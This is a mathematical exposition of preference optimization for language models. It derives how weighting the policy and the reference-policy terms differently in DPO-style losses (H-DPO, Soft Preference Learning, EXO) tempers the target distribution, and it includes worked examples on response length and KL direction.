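# What tempering the reference policy does to the target of preference optimization

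## Preference losses, the reference policy and the Bayesian reading

Preference optimization methods adjust a language model using comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training makes responses like it more likely. Most of these methods compare the model in training with a frozen earlier model, the reference policy, written π_ref. The weight of the reference in the training loss affects the target distribution over responses, and several recent methods deliberately change that weight. The effect of such a change is hard to understand without the standard case, in which the reference has its ordinary weight.

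### Policies, pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The theory uses only these whole-response probabilities, so a policy π is a probability distribution π(y|x) over complete responses y for each prompt x. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy selects actions, and here each action is a complete response.

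Preference data consist of triples: a prompt x, the response y_w that a rater preferred, and the response y_l that the rater rejected. In the textbook case, both responses come from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on good example responses, and that model also serves as π_ref. But in *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had no such model for one set of 170,000 dialogues, because the responses came from an unknown model. They fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference, so their reference already contained some of the preference information.

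Raters disagree a good deal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two well-known projects. A model of preferences thus has to predict probabilities, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a score r(x, y), the reward, and assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

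Suppose 80 out of 100 people prefer response A to response B. The odds are 4 to 1, and the reward difference is log 4, about 1.39. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves this difference unchanged, so the comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that replacing pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards is already an approximation. For example, if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce these preferences.

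### The KL-regularized objective and its maximizer

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first fit a reward function to the pairs by maximum likelihood. They then train the policy to maximize

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient β > 0 sets the price of moving away from the reference.

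Korbak and colleagues stress that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent this. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty is useful in practice because a learned reward is accurate only on text similar to its training text.

The maximizer takes three lines to find. With the prompt left out of the notation, the two terms of the objective combine into

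J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y) · log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator inside the logarithm does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), turns it into a distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* back gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at π = π*. So π* is the unique maximizer.

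For two responses, Z drops out and the formula becomes a sum of log-odds:

log[π*(A)/π*(B)] = log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

The table works this out for the 80/20 case, in a toy world where A and B are the only possible responses.

| β | Factor by which the reward multiplies the odds of A | π*(A) if π_ref(A) = 50% | π*(A) if π_ref(A) = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 94% | 64% |
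| 0.1 | 1,048,576 | 99.9999% | 99.999% |

The bottom row is the realistic one. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the preference odds to a power between 10 and 100.

### From the maximizer to the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the trick as reading the result about the maximizer in reverse. Every reward function has an optimal policy, so one can solve for the reward in terms of that policy:

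r(x, y) = β · log π*(y|x) − β · log π_ref(y|x) + β · log Z(x).

The last term looks fatal, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only reward differences between responses to the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. Putting a trainable policy π_θ in the place of π* gives the loss for one triple:

L = −log σ( β · [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)] − β · [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

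The quantity β · log π_θ − β · log π_ref is the implicit reward, and the argument of σ is the difference in this reward between the two responses. The formula includes β twice because later variants use different coefficients for the two log terms.

Training normally starts from π_θ = π_ref. The margin is then zero for every pair, so every pair has loss log 2, however unequal the reference probabilities are. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with weight β·σ(−margin). This weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin grows.

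This stops at the margin m that minimizes the expected loss. If 80% of the labels favour A, that loss is −0.8 · log σ(m) − 0.2 · log σ(−m), which is smallest where σ(m) = 0.8, so at m = log 4. The policy's log-odds for A then exceed the reference's by (log 4)/β, as in the formula for π*. DPO and RLHF therefore share a target distribution, meaning the distribution that minimizes the loss when the policy can represent any distribution and the data are unlimited.

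Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence holds only if π* ranks the preferred response first, and that this condition fails when π_ref is too heavily against that response. In the top row of the table, for example, four people in five prefer A, yet π* gives B a probability of 69%. With the 10% reference, π* ranks B first for any β above about 0.63.

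The condition given by Yang and colleagues marks where the target goes against the majority, but it may not mark where the equivalence breaks. Z(x) cancels whatever the sign of the log-odds, and with unlimited data the two optima coincide whether or not the condition holds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the RLHF optimum can also favour the rejected response. They also argue that the gradient weakens before the policy's ranking has flipped, but this affects the path of training and does not change the target.

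The ideal case rests on assumptions that matter later:

- Every response has positive probability under π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues need this for their proof, and *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which replaces the KL divergence with other divergences, needs it as well. If π_ref(y) = 0, no finite reward can make π*(y) positive. Language models usually meet the condition on paper, because their output layer gives every token some probability, but that probability can be vanishingly small.
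- The policy is unrestricted. A real network has finitely many parameters, and π* may lie outside the set of distributions that it can represent.
- The data are unlimited, and the comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through other responses. Where a link is missing, the loss leaves the relative probabilities open.

The DPO derivation also takes the Bradley-Terry model to be correct.

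### Entropy and cross-entropy

The KL penalty is a sum of two familiar quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref).

Here H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) · log π(y) is the entropy, which is large when π spreads its probability widely. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) = −Σ_y π(y) · log π_ref(y) is large when π often produces responses that are improbable under the reference. The objective becomes

J(π) = E_π[r] + β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref).

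Without the cross-entropy term, the maximizer is proportional to exp(r/β) and no longer depends on the reference policy. Only the entropy term keeps the optimum spread out. Without it, the objective is linear in π, so the response with the largest r(y) + β · log π_ref(y) gets all the probability.

This helps explain why two papers seem to contradict each other. Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing collapse onto a few responses, while Slocum and colleagues blame it for such a collapse. Any β > 0 preserves some spread compared with using no penalty, but a β of 0.1 preserves almost none of the actual division of opinion. If β is raised to 1, the reference policy determines the outcome in the 10% column of the table. Because β weights both the entropy and the cross-entropy, Slocum and colleagues give each term its own coefficient.

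### The reference as a prior

π* has the same form as a Bayesian posterior, which is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. Korbak and colleagues treat π* as an actual posterior, with the reference policy as the prior over responses and exp(r/β) in the role of the likelihood.

To make exp(r) a genuine probability they assume that rewards are never positive, and they set β = 1. They then introduce a yes-or-no event O with P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)). If r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, O = 1 means "this text is inoffensive", and Bayes' rule gives

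P(y | O = 1) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)) / P(O = 1).

This is π*, the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. The sign restriction is mild, because subtracting a constant can bring any reward with an upper bound below zero, and the constant cancels when we divide by Z.

Training enters through an inequality. For any policy π,

log P(O = 1) ≥ E_π[r] − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

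The right-hand side is the training objective at β = 1. Statisticians call it a variational bound, or evidence lower bound, and maximize it to find the best available approximation to a posterior they cannot compute. The two sides differ by KL(π ‖ π*), so with Z = P(O = 1) the inequality restates the identity that gave the maximizer. Using another value of β is equivalent to rescaling the reward. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) to the power 1/β, setting β = 0.1 has the same effect as counting the same evidence ten times. The power posteriors of Bayesian statistics, which a later section discusses, are also defined by an exponent on the likelihood.

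Korbak and colleagues value this view because it separates choosing a target from approximating it. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use this separation in *Agentic Monte Carlo* to approximate π* for models they can reach only through a paid interface and cannot retrain. Their method runs several attempts at a task in parallel. At intervals, it drops the unpromising attempts and duplicates the promising ones, using a small network that predicts future reward. In three simulated environments (online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game), the method beat prompting. With enough computation at run time, it also beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that updates the weights. The network estimates expected reward, but the theory calls for the logarithm of an expected exponential, so the method samples from π* only approximately.

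On the size of β the Bayesian view is not much help. Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers limited guidance on such settings.

In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (September 2026) derives π* with a Lagrange multiplier and calls it a Gibbs posterior, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as a "pseudo-likelihood". A small β concentrates this posterior on the responses with the highest reward, and a large β keeps it close to π_ref. Fan limits the equivalence to objectives and does not claim that practical RLHF algorithms reach π*.

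Gibbs posterior is a term from generalized Bayesian statistics. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) update a prior over a parameter θ when they have no trustworthy likelihood, only a loss l(θ, x) that measures how badly θ fits the data x. They minimize expected loss plus the KL divergence from the prior, and the solution is proportional to exp(−l(θ, x)) times the prior. Setting the loss to −r/β gives exactly π*.

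The algebra is the same, but the distributions describe different things. The posterior of Bissiri and colleagues describes beliefs about an unknown quantity and normally narrows as observations accumulate. π* is a distribution over responses, from which a model draws its output. More preference data make the estimate of r more precise but do not add factors to exp(r/β), so they do not narrow π*.

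DPO also has an ordinary likelihood, the Bradley-Terry probability of the raters' labels, which training maximizes over the parameters of π_θ. This likelihood is separate from exp(r/β), and DPO puts no prior on the parameters. Statistical results about posteriors over parameters therefore do not apply to π* just because the formulas match.

In all these versions, β changes only the exponent of the reward factor exp(r). That exponent, the reward power, is 1/β, while the exponent of π_ref, the reference power, is 1 for every β. Bayes' rule also uses the prior with exponent 1. In losses with unequal coefficients on the policy and the reference, the reference power is no longer 1. What happens if we raise the prior to a power other than 1?

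## The target distribution when policy and reference carry different exponents

With separate numbers in place of the two β's in the DPO loss, the loss for one triple becomes

L = −log σ( a · [log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)] − b · [log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)] ).

The implicit reward is now a · log π − b · log π_ref, where the notation again omits the prompt. The policy coefficient a must be positive, and the reference coefficient b can be zero or more. DPO is the case a = b = β.

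### Deriving the target

Suppose a share p of raters prefers response A to response B. The expected loss is smallest where σ(margin) = p, just as in DPO, because this step does not depend on what the margin consists of. At the optimum, then,

a · log[π*(A)/π*(B)] − b · log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] = log[p/(1 − p)].

Under the Bradley-Terry model the right-hand side equals r(A) − r(B). Moving the reference term across and dividing by a gives

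log[π*(A)/π*(B)] = (b/a) · log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (r(A) − r(B))/a.

If B stays the same while A runs through all the other responses, these equations determine every probability up to one common factor. The probabilities must sum to one, which settles the factor:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(b/a) · exp(r(y)/a) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)^(b/a) · exp(r(y)/a).

The target distribution raises the reference policy to the power b/a and the exponentiated reward to the power 1/a. Setting a = b = β gives the familiar formula, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls "the foundation of direct preference optimization methods".

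The usual derivation starts from a reward and a policy that maximizes it. Working from pairs is more direct. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) takes this approach for DPO, where the reference model and the preference data determine the optimal policy's likelihood ratios without a reward model or Z.

### The objective behind the loss

The same distribution maximizes

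J(π) = E_π[r] + a · H(π) − b · H(π, π_ref),

which gives the entropy and cross-entropy terms separate coefficients. To see this, write all three terms as one sum and take out −a:

J(π) = −a · Σ_y π(y) · log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y)^(b/a) · exp(r(y)/a)) ] = a · log Z − a · KL(π ‖ π*).

For any a > 0, π* is the unique maximizer, as in the standard case. Slocum and colleagues prove the link between this objective and the pairwise loss in an appendix. Several intermediate lines of the proof give the reference term the wrong sign, but the final formula is correct.

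Reinforcement learning researchers usually write the objective differently, as a KL penalty plus an entropy bonus. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, analysed KL regularization this way and treated the additional entropy term as the more general case. *FERPO* (2026) uses an entropy bonus with weight τ and a KL penalty with weight λ, and arrives at the identity above with τ + λ in place of a. In that notation b = λ, and the general objective reads

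J(π) = E_π[r] − b · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (a − b) · H(π).

A positive entropy bonus therefore means that a > b and that the reference power is below 1. If a < b, the last term penalizes entropy, but the maximizer is still unique because the total weight on entropy, including the part inside the KL penalty, is a.

*FERPO* assumes that its normalizing integral is finite. For language, the equivalent condition is a finite Z, which needs more care here than in DPO. With a bounded reward, Z is always finite at a reference power of 1. At a power of 0.5, a response with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ enters the sum with weight 10⁻²⁰, and there are enormous numbers of such responses. The sum might diverge if responses could be arbitrarily long, but a maximum length prevents this.

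### Two ways to read the same loss

The implicit reward equals a · [log π − log π_ref^(b/a)]. The general loss is therefore an ordinary DPO loss with β = a and the normalized distribution π_ref^(b/a) as the reference, since the normalizing constant cancels within each pair. Any result about the target of DPO also applies here, with the tempered reference as the prior.

For b > 0 the target also factors another way:

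π*(y) ∝ [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/b) ]^(b/a).

The expression in brackets is the DPO target for β = b with the original reference. The outer exponent raises this whole distribution to the power b/a.

Both readings are correct, but they can leave different impressions. Suppose a doubles while b stays the same. On the first reading the prior has become weaker and β has doubled. On the second, the DPO policy has become flatter and nothing else has happened. The second is easier to reason with, because it shows at once that the order of the responses has not changed. Taking logarithms confirms it:

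log π*(y) = [ r(y) + b · log π_ref(y) ] / a − log Z.

The ranking of the responses depends on r + b · log π_ref, so b alone determines how far the reference can override the raters' preferences. Changing a only affects how strongly the probabilities reflect that ranking. In the earlier example, where raters preferred A 80/20 and the reference gave A only 10%, π* put B first for any β above about 0.63. That threshold applies to b, whatever the value of a.

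### Three movements in the (a, b) plane

The formula allows three simple changes.

- **Reward tempering** changes a and b together, with a = b, as β does in DPO. Only the reward power moves.
- **Global tempering** changes a at constant b. Both powers change by the same factor, so the whole target goes up or down in temperature.
- **Reference-only tempering** changes b at constant a. The reward power stays at 1/a and only the reference power moves.

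The next table applies them to the 80/20 example with π_ref(A) = 10%. The reward contributes odds of 4 to 1 for A, and the reference contributes odds of 1 to 9.

| Change from a = b = 1 | a | b | Reference power | Reward power | Odds of A | π*(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/9 | 31% |
| Reward tempering | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 16/9 | 64% |
| Global tempering, flatter | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 40% |
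| Global tempering, sharper | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 16/81 | 16% |
| Reference-only tempering | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4/3 | 57% |

The reference power alone does not determine how much influence the reference has. The two rows with a reference power of 0.5 rank the responses differently. Global tempering weakens the reward along with the reference, so B stays ahead of A. Reference-only tempering leaves the reward at full weight, and A overtakes B.

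The toy example understates the reference's influence. Whole responses contain hundreds of tokens, so the log-probabilities of two of them can easily differ by 50. At b = 0.1, that gap contributes 5 to the comparison, while an 80/20 preference contributes 1.39. Halving b would reduce the gap's contribution to 2.5, which still outweighs the preference.

Pushing each movement to its extreme gives six different limits.

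| Limit | What the target approaches |
|---|---|
| a = b → 0 | The responses with the highest reward; ties split in proportion to π_ref |
| a = b → ∞ | π_ref |
| a → 0, b constant | The response with the highest r + b · log π_ref |
| a → ∞, b constant | The uniform distribution over all responses |
| b → 0, a constant | A distribution proportional to exp(r/a) |
| b → ∞, a constant | The single response that π_ref makes most probable |

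In the last row, a very heavy weight on the reference makes the policy collapse onto the reference's most probable response, because the entropy term no longer grows in proportion to the cross-entropy term. Increasing the weight leads back to π_ref only along the diagonal, where a = b.

As a goes to 0 at constant b, the target concentrates on the most probable response of the DPO policy with β = b. The pairwise loss has a target for every positive a, however small, but at a = 0 the trained policy drops out of the loss and there is nothing to train. The limit b → 0 is better behaved, because only the reference drops out. This leaves a prior under which all token strings are equally likely, and there are far more long strings than short ones. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes the related problem that a policy can raise its entropy just by writing longer responses.

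### H-DPO and Soft Preference Learning

Two published methods use the general loss unchanged. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) introduce H-DPO, named after the symbol for entropy, in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, and Slocum and colleagues introduce Soft Preference Learning. Both use a new parameter α to weight the entropy term, but they define it differently.

| Method | a | b | Target distribution, up to Z | Changing only α | Changing only β |
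|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β | β | π_ref · exp(r/β) | (no α) | Reward tempering |
| H-DPO | αβ | β | π_ref^(1/α) · exp(r/(αβ)) | Global tempering | Only the reward power moves; the reference power stays at 1/α |
| Soft Preference Learning | α | β | π_ref^(β/α) · exp(r/α) | Global tempering | Reference-only tempering |

H-DPO defines α as the ratio a/b, so α = 1 gives DPO, while Soft Preference Learning uses α for the policy coefficient a itself, so α = β gives DPO. At β = 0.1, setting α = 0.9 in H-DPO makes a equal to 0.09, and the target is slightly sharper than the DPO policy. The same setting in Soft Preference Learning makes a equal to 0.9, and the target has nine times the temperature of the DPO policy.

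In both methods b = β, so a change in α leaves b alone. The factorization from before then gives

π_H-DPO ∝ π_DPO^(1/α) and π_SPL ∝ π_DPO^(β/α),

where π_DPO is the DPO target for the same β. Slocum and colleagues derive the second formula and call α/β a global temperature. It is tempting to look at π_ref^(β/α) and conclude that a larger α weakens the prior. It does, but it weakens the preferences by the same factor, and a response that came second under DPO still comes second. Someone who wants a weaker prior and nothing else has to lower β at constant α in Soft Preference Learning. In H-DPO the same step takes two changes, for instance halving β and doubling α, so that αβ stays the same.

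The two groups make opposite adjustments. Slocum and colleagues want more varied output, so they mostly set α above β. Omura and colleagues are more interested in α slightly below 1. They argue that users often sample from a finished model at a temperature below 1 anyway, with no guarantee that the sharpened distribution is optimal for the training objective, so H-DPO builds the sharpening into that objective.

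Reference-only tempering is rarer, but *RainbowPO* (2024) comes close. It raises the reference to a power α between 0 and 1 and mixes it with a hypothetical policy that favours the preferred response by the same amount in every pair. That policy adds only a constant margin to the loss. Ignoring this margin and the method's length normalization, the coefficients are a = β and b = αβ.

#### Indifferent raters and the start of training

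If the raters are indifferent between all responses, r is constant and the target of DPO is π_ref. With unequal coefficients, the target is π_ref^(b/a), normalized. In the two-response world, a loss with a = 2b would therefore raise a response from 10% to 25% even though the raters had no preference, and a loss with a = b/2 would lower it from 10% to about 1%. Omura and colleagues mention in a footnote that their modified penalty is not a true divergence, because it is not zero when the two distributions are equal. In practice, the penalty no longer has its minimum at the reference.

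The start of training changes too. Where DPO begins with a margin of zero for every pair, the general loss begins with

(a − b) · [log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)].

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, consider a pair whose log-probabilities under the reference differ by 50. When the reference favours the preferred response, the margin starts at 5 and the pair has almost no gradient. When it favours the rejected response, the margin starts at −5 and the gradient is close to its maximum. Early training is therefore driven mainly by pairs where the reference and the raters disagree if a > b, and gives more weight to pairs where they agree if a < b.

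#### A prior that contains the policy

Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, offer another account of H-DPO. They keep a single coefficient β on both terms and replace the reference with a prior ζ ∝ π_ref · π^(1−α), which includes the policy in training. (They write η for this α.) Substituting ζ into the DPO loss does reproduce H-DPO, because

β · log π − β · log π_ref − β · (1 − α) · log π = αβ · log π − β · log π_ref.

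The target is also the same, provided one solves for it correctly. The standard formula π ∝ ζ · exp(r/β) now has π on both sides, because ζ depends on π. Collecting the powers of π gives π^α ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), and taking the αth root gives the H-DPO target.

A prior that depends on π seems less helpful as an explanation than a tempered reference. Tutunov and colleagues derive their optimal policy for a prior that does not depend on π. If the prior changes with π, its normalizing constant changes too, and the KL-regularized objective gains a term that H-DPO does not have. This difference does not appear in the pairwise loss because normalizing constants cancel there. A prior of π_ref^(1/α) with coefficient αβ gives the same loss and stays fixed during training.

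### Global temperature and sampling temperature

In most language model software, setting the temperature to t raises the next-token probabilities to the power 1/t and renormalizes them at every step. Global tempering instead raises the probability of the whole response to a power and normalizes once. The results differ because the step-by-step normalizing constants depend on the text so far.

A two-step model is enough to show this. It begins with X (55%) or Y (45%). Y has only one continuation, while X has two, with probabilities of 90% and 10%.

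| Response | Original | Global temperature 2 | Token-level temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, likely continuation | 49.5% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Y | 45.0% | 41.7% | 47.5% |
| X, unlikely continuation | 5.5% | 14.6% | 13.1% |

Token-level temperature flattens both the first choice and the choice after X, so the flattening applies twice to the best response but only once to Y, and Y becomes more likely than the best response. Slocum and colleagues point out that global temperature preserves the order of the responses. Training on the general loss is one way to approach the global version, which would otherwise require a sum over all possible responses.

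### Exponents that leave the target unchanged

An exponent on the policy does not always temper the target. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, train a policy π_θ but apply the KL-regularized objective to a mixture of it and the reference:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_θ(y)^β_π · π_ref(y)^(1−β_π).

The coefficient of the KL penalty is β_r. EXO (efficient exact optimization) builds on a theorem that, if the policy can represent any distribution, the best π_θ is the ordinary DPO target with β = β_π · β_r, so only the product of the two factors affects the target.

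The proof takes two steps. The objective is the standard one with π_mix in the role of the policy, so at the optimum

π_mix(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β_r).

Now insert the definition of π_mix and divide both sides by π_ref^(1−β_π):

π_θ(y)^β_π ∝ π_ref(y)^β_π · exp(r(y)/β_r).

Both π_θ and π_ref carry the exponent β_π, so taking the root restores the reference power to 1:

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/(β_π · β_r)).

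In the running example with β_π = 0.5 and β_r = 1, the best mixture has odds of 4/9 for A. These odds are the square root of π_θ's odds times the square root of 1/9, so π_θ's odds are 16/9. π_θ therefore gives A a probability of 64%, the same as DPO reaches at β = 0.5.

The result depends on the exponents in the mixture summing to 1. Without the factor π_ref^(1−β_π), the second step would be π_θ^β_π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β_r), and the solution would be π_ref^(1/β_π) · exp(r/(β_π · β_r)), which is the H-DPO target with α = β_π and β = β_r. With the factor, the implicit reward of EXO is β_r · β_π · (log π_θ − log π_ref), so a = b = β_π · β_r. Changing β_π and β_r while keeping their product constant does not move the point in the (a, b) plane, and changing the product is reward tempering.

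Ji and colleagues present the split as connecting two familiar methods. At β_π = 1, the policy itself is trained under the full penalty β, as in reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm RLHF traditionally uses. At β_r = 1, the exponent β applies entirely to the policy, as in DPO.

The same algebra gives a way to change β after training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates a result by Liu and colleagues that mixing a DPO optimum with the reference, with exponents λ and 1 − λ, gives the optimum for β/λ. With λ = 0.5, a policy for β = 0.1 becomes one for β = 0.2. This is exact for whole responses, but averaging the two models' token scores at each step is only approximate, for the same reason that token-level and global temperature differ.

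### When the policy cannot reach the target

All these results about targets assume an unrestricted policy, but Ji and colleagues cite a proof by Lin and colleagues that token-by-token models cannot represent every distribution of the form π_ref · exp(r/β). If the model cannot represent π*, training can at best reach the nearest policy it can represent, which may differ between two losses with the same target.

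When the policy is restricted, maximizing the RLHF objective still means minimizing the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π*). This divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so it is large when the policy often produces responses that are improbable under the target. The forward divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over the target's responses instead and is large when the policy gives little probability to responses that are common under the target.

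Suppose, for example, that the target distribution assigns 48% probability to British spelling for both of two words, 48% to American spelling for both, and 4% to a mix. Under the policy, each word independently has probability q of British spelling, and q is the only parameter.

| Distribution | Both British | Mixed | Both American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 48% | 4% | 48% |
| Best policy by forward KL (q = 0.5) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
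| A best policy by reverse KL (q ≈ 0.94) | 89% | 11% | 0.3% |

The forward fit covers both conventions but produces mixed spelling half the time. The reverse fit uses one convention almost exclusively (the mirror image, with q ≈ 0.06, is equally good). Ji and colleagues prefer the reverse fit because its output is mostly text that has high probability under the target. Neither fit is satisfactory for anyone who wants the model to represent both groups of writers.

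Ji and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely many responses per prompt drawn from the reference, EXO follows the gradient of KL(π_mix ‖ π*_β_r), where π*_β_r is the DPO target for β = β_r. In the same limit, a generalized DPO loss follows the gradient of the forward divergence KL(π*_β_r ‖ π_mix). Their conclusion that DPO itself is a forward-KL method is looser, because ordinary DPO compares only two responses at a time. It minimizes a forward divergence between the choice probabilities for each pair, averaged over the pairs in the data, so for a restricted policy the solution also depends on which pairs the data contain.

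The split between β_π and β_r matters here because it changes both distributions inside the divergence. Ji and colleagues varied the split while holding the product β_πβ_r at 0.05. GPT-4 preferred EXO's dialogue responses to those of the fine-tuned starting model between 76.5% and 83.5% of the time. With 100 prompts per setting, this spread could be mostly noise.

Swapping the direction of the divergence can even change the optimum of an unrestricted policy when raters disagree. For training directly on preference pairs, Ji and colleagues replace each label with probabilities of 1 − ε for the preferred response and ε for the other, with ε = 0.001, and minimize the reverse divergence from the policy's implied choice to these probabilities. If a share p of the labels favours A, the minimum lies at a margin of

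(2p − 1) · log[(1 − ε)/ε].

For an 80/20 split this is about 4.14, compared with 1.39 for DPO, so the policy's implied preference for A is 98% instead of 80%. The theorem about an unchanged optimum applies when EXO works from a given reward. On the same divided labels, however, this pairwise version has a sharper target than DPO, and the sharpness depends on ε.

The case for H-DPO also relies on a restricted policy. Omura and colleagues fit a single bell curve to a reference with two peaks. Minimizing the reverse divergence can leave the curve stretched across both peaks, with much of its mass between them, even though this divergence has a reputation for picking one. Cutting the weight on entropy to 0.6 makes the curve settle on one peak. The optimum for an unrestricted policy would be π_ref^(1/0.6), which keeps both peaks and makes each narrower. Global tempering therefore always sharpens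 the target, but whether it removes a peak depends on what the policy can represent.

The direction of the KL divergence doesn't determine how diverse the resulting policy will be, either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the labels "mode seeking" for reverse KL and "mass covering" for forward KL are too simple, because the regularizer helps shape the target. When the penalty is weak or all correct answers receive equal rewards, both kinds of regularization tend to produce a concentrated target, and a policy that fits it well will also be concentrated.

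## Reference-free losses, moving references and response length

Setting b = 0 removes the reference policy from the general loss. The target becomes proportional to exp(r(y)/a), as if every complete response had the same prior probability. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* derives this loss from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty.

This prior puts almost all its probability on gibberish of the maximum length, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of V tokens, one of which ends the response, there are (V − 1)^(n−1) responses of n tokens, counting the end token. Without a maximum length, the prior cannot sum to one.

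### How a flattened reference lengthens responses

The trouble starts well before b reaches zero. Take a reference that, at every step, gives probability 0.1 to the end token and 0.1 to each of nine other tokens. A response of n tokens has probability 10^(−n), there are 9^(n−1) such responses, and the average length is 10. Raising the reference to the power ρ = b/a gives all responses of length n a total weight of

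9^(n−1) · 10^(−ρn) = 10^(−ρ) · (9 · 10^(−ρ))^(n−1).

The continuing mass per step is 9 · 10^(−ρ), which equals 0.9 at ρ = 1. When ρ is below log₁₀ 9, about 0.954, this mass exceeds 1, so the weights grow with length and their sum diverges. A bounded reward cannot prevent the divergence, because it keeps exp(r/a) between two positive constants.

The next table assumes indifferent raters and, in the last column, allows only responses that end within 1,000 tokens.

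| Reference power ρ | Continuing mass per step | Average length, no cap | Average length, cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.97 | 0.964 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.96 | 0.987 | 76 | 76 |
| 0.9 | 1.133 | no distribution | 992.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.846 | no distribution | 999.5 |
| 0 | 9 | no distribution | 999.9 |

The length cap makes Z finite again, but it then determines the response length. In H-DPO, where ρ = 1/α, Z diverges in this example at α = 1.05 without the cap.

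When the reference writes longer responses, the sum diverges at values of ρ closer to 1. If the end token has probability 0.5% at every step and two other tokens share the rest equally, the average length is 200 and the sum diverges for any ρ below about 0.993. In a real model the probability of stopping depends on the text, and the sum can stay finite if that probability rises toward 1 as the response gets longer.

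The pairwise loss never computes Z, so training can run without any sign that the target does not exist. Individual pairs still create pressure towards length. If each token lowers the reference's log-probability by 1 on average, 100 extra tokens lower it by 100. Setting ρ = 0.5 halves that gap to 50, so the longer response's odds are e^50 times higher than at ρ = 1, even when raters are indifferent.

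An explicit length term can counteract this. Tutunov and colleagues show that R-DPO, a DPO variant with such a term, has a prior proportional to π_ref · exp(−c|y|), where |y| is the number of tokens and c is a constant. In the ten-token example with ρ = 0.9, including the exponential factor would make the sum finite again for any c above 0.125.

### Tempering tokens instead of whole responses

A reference tempered one token at a time always remains a distribution over the next token. In the ten-token example, tempering does not change the reference because ten equal probabilities stay equal after renormalization, so the average length remains 10.

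*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) expresses token-level tempering as π_ref(y)^ρ divided by the product of the normalizing constants at every step. This product does not cancel between the two responses in a pair because their prefixes differ. Running the reference model at a higher temperature during training therefore differs from lowering b. For ρ < 1, every step's constant is at least 1, so dividing by the product works as a length penalty.

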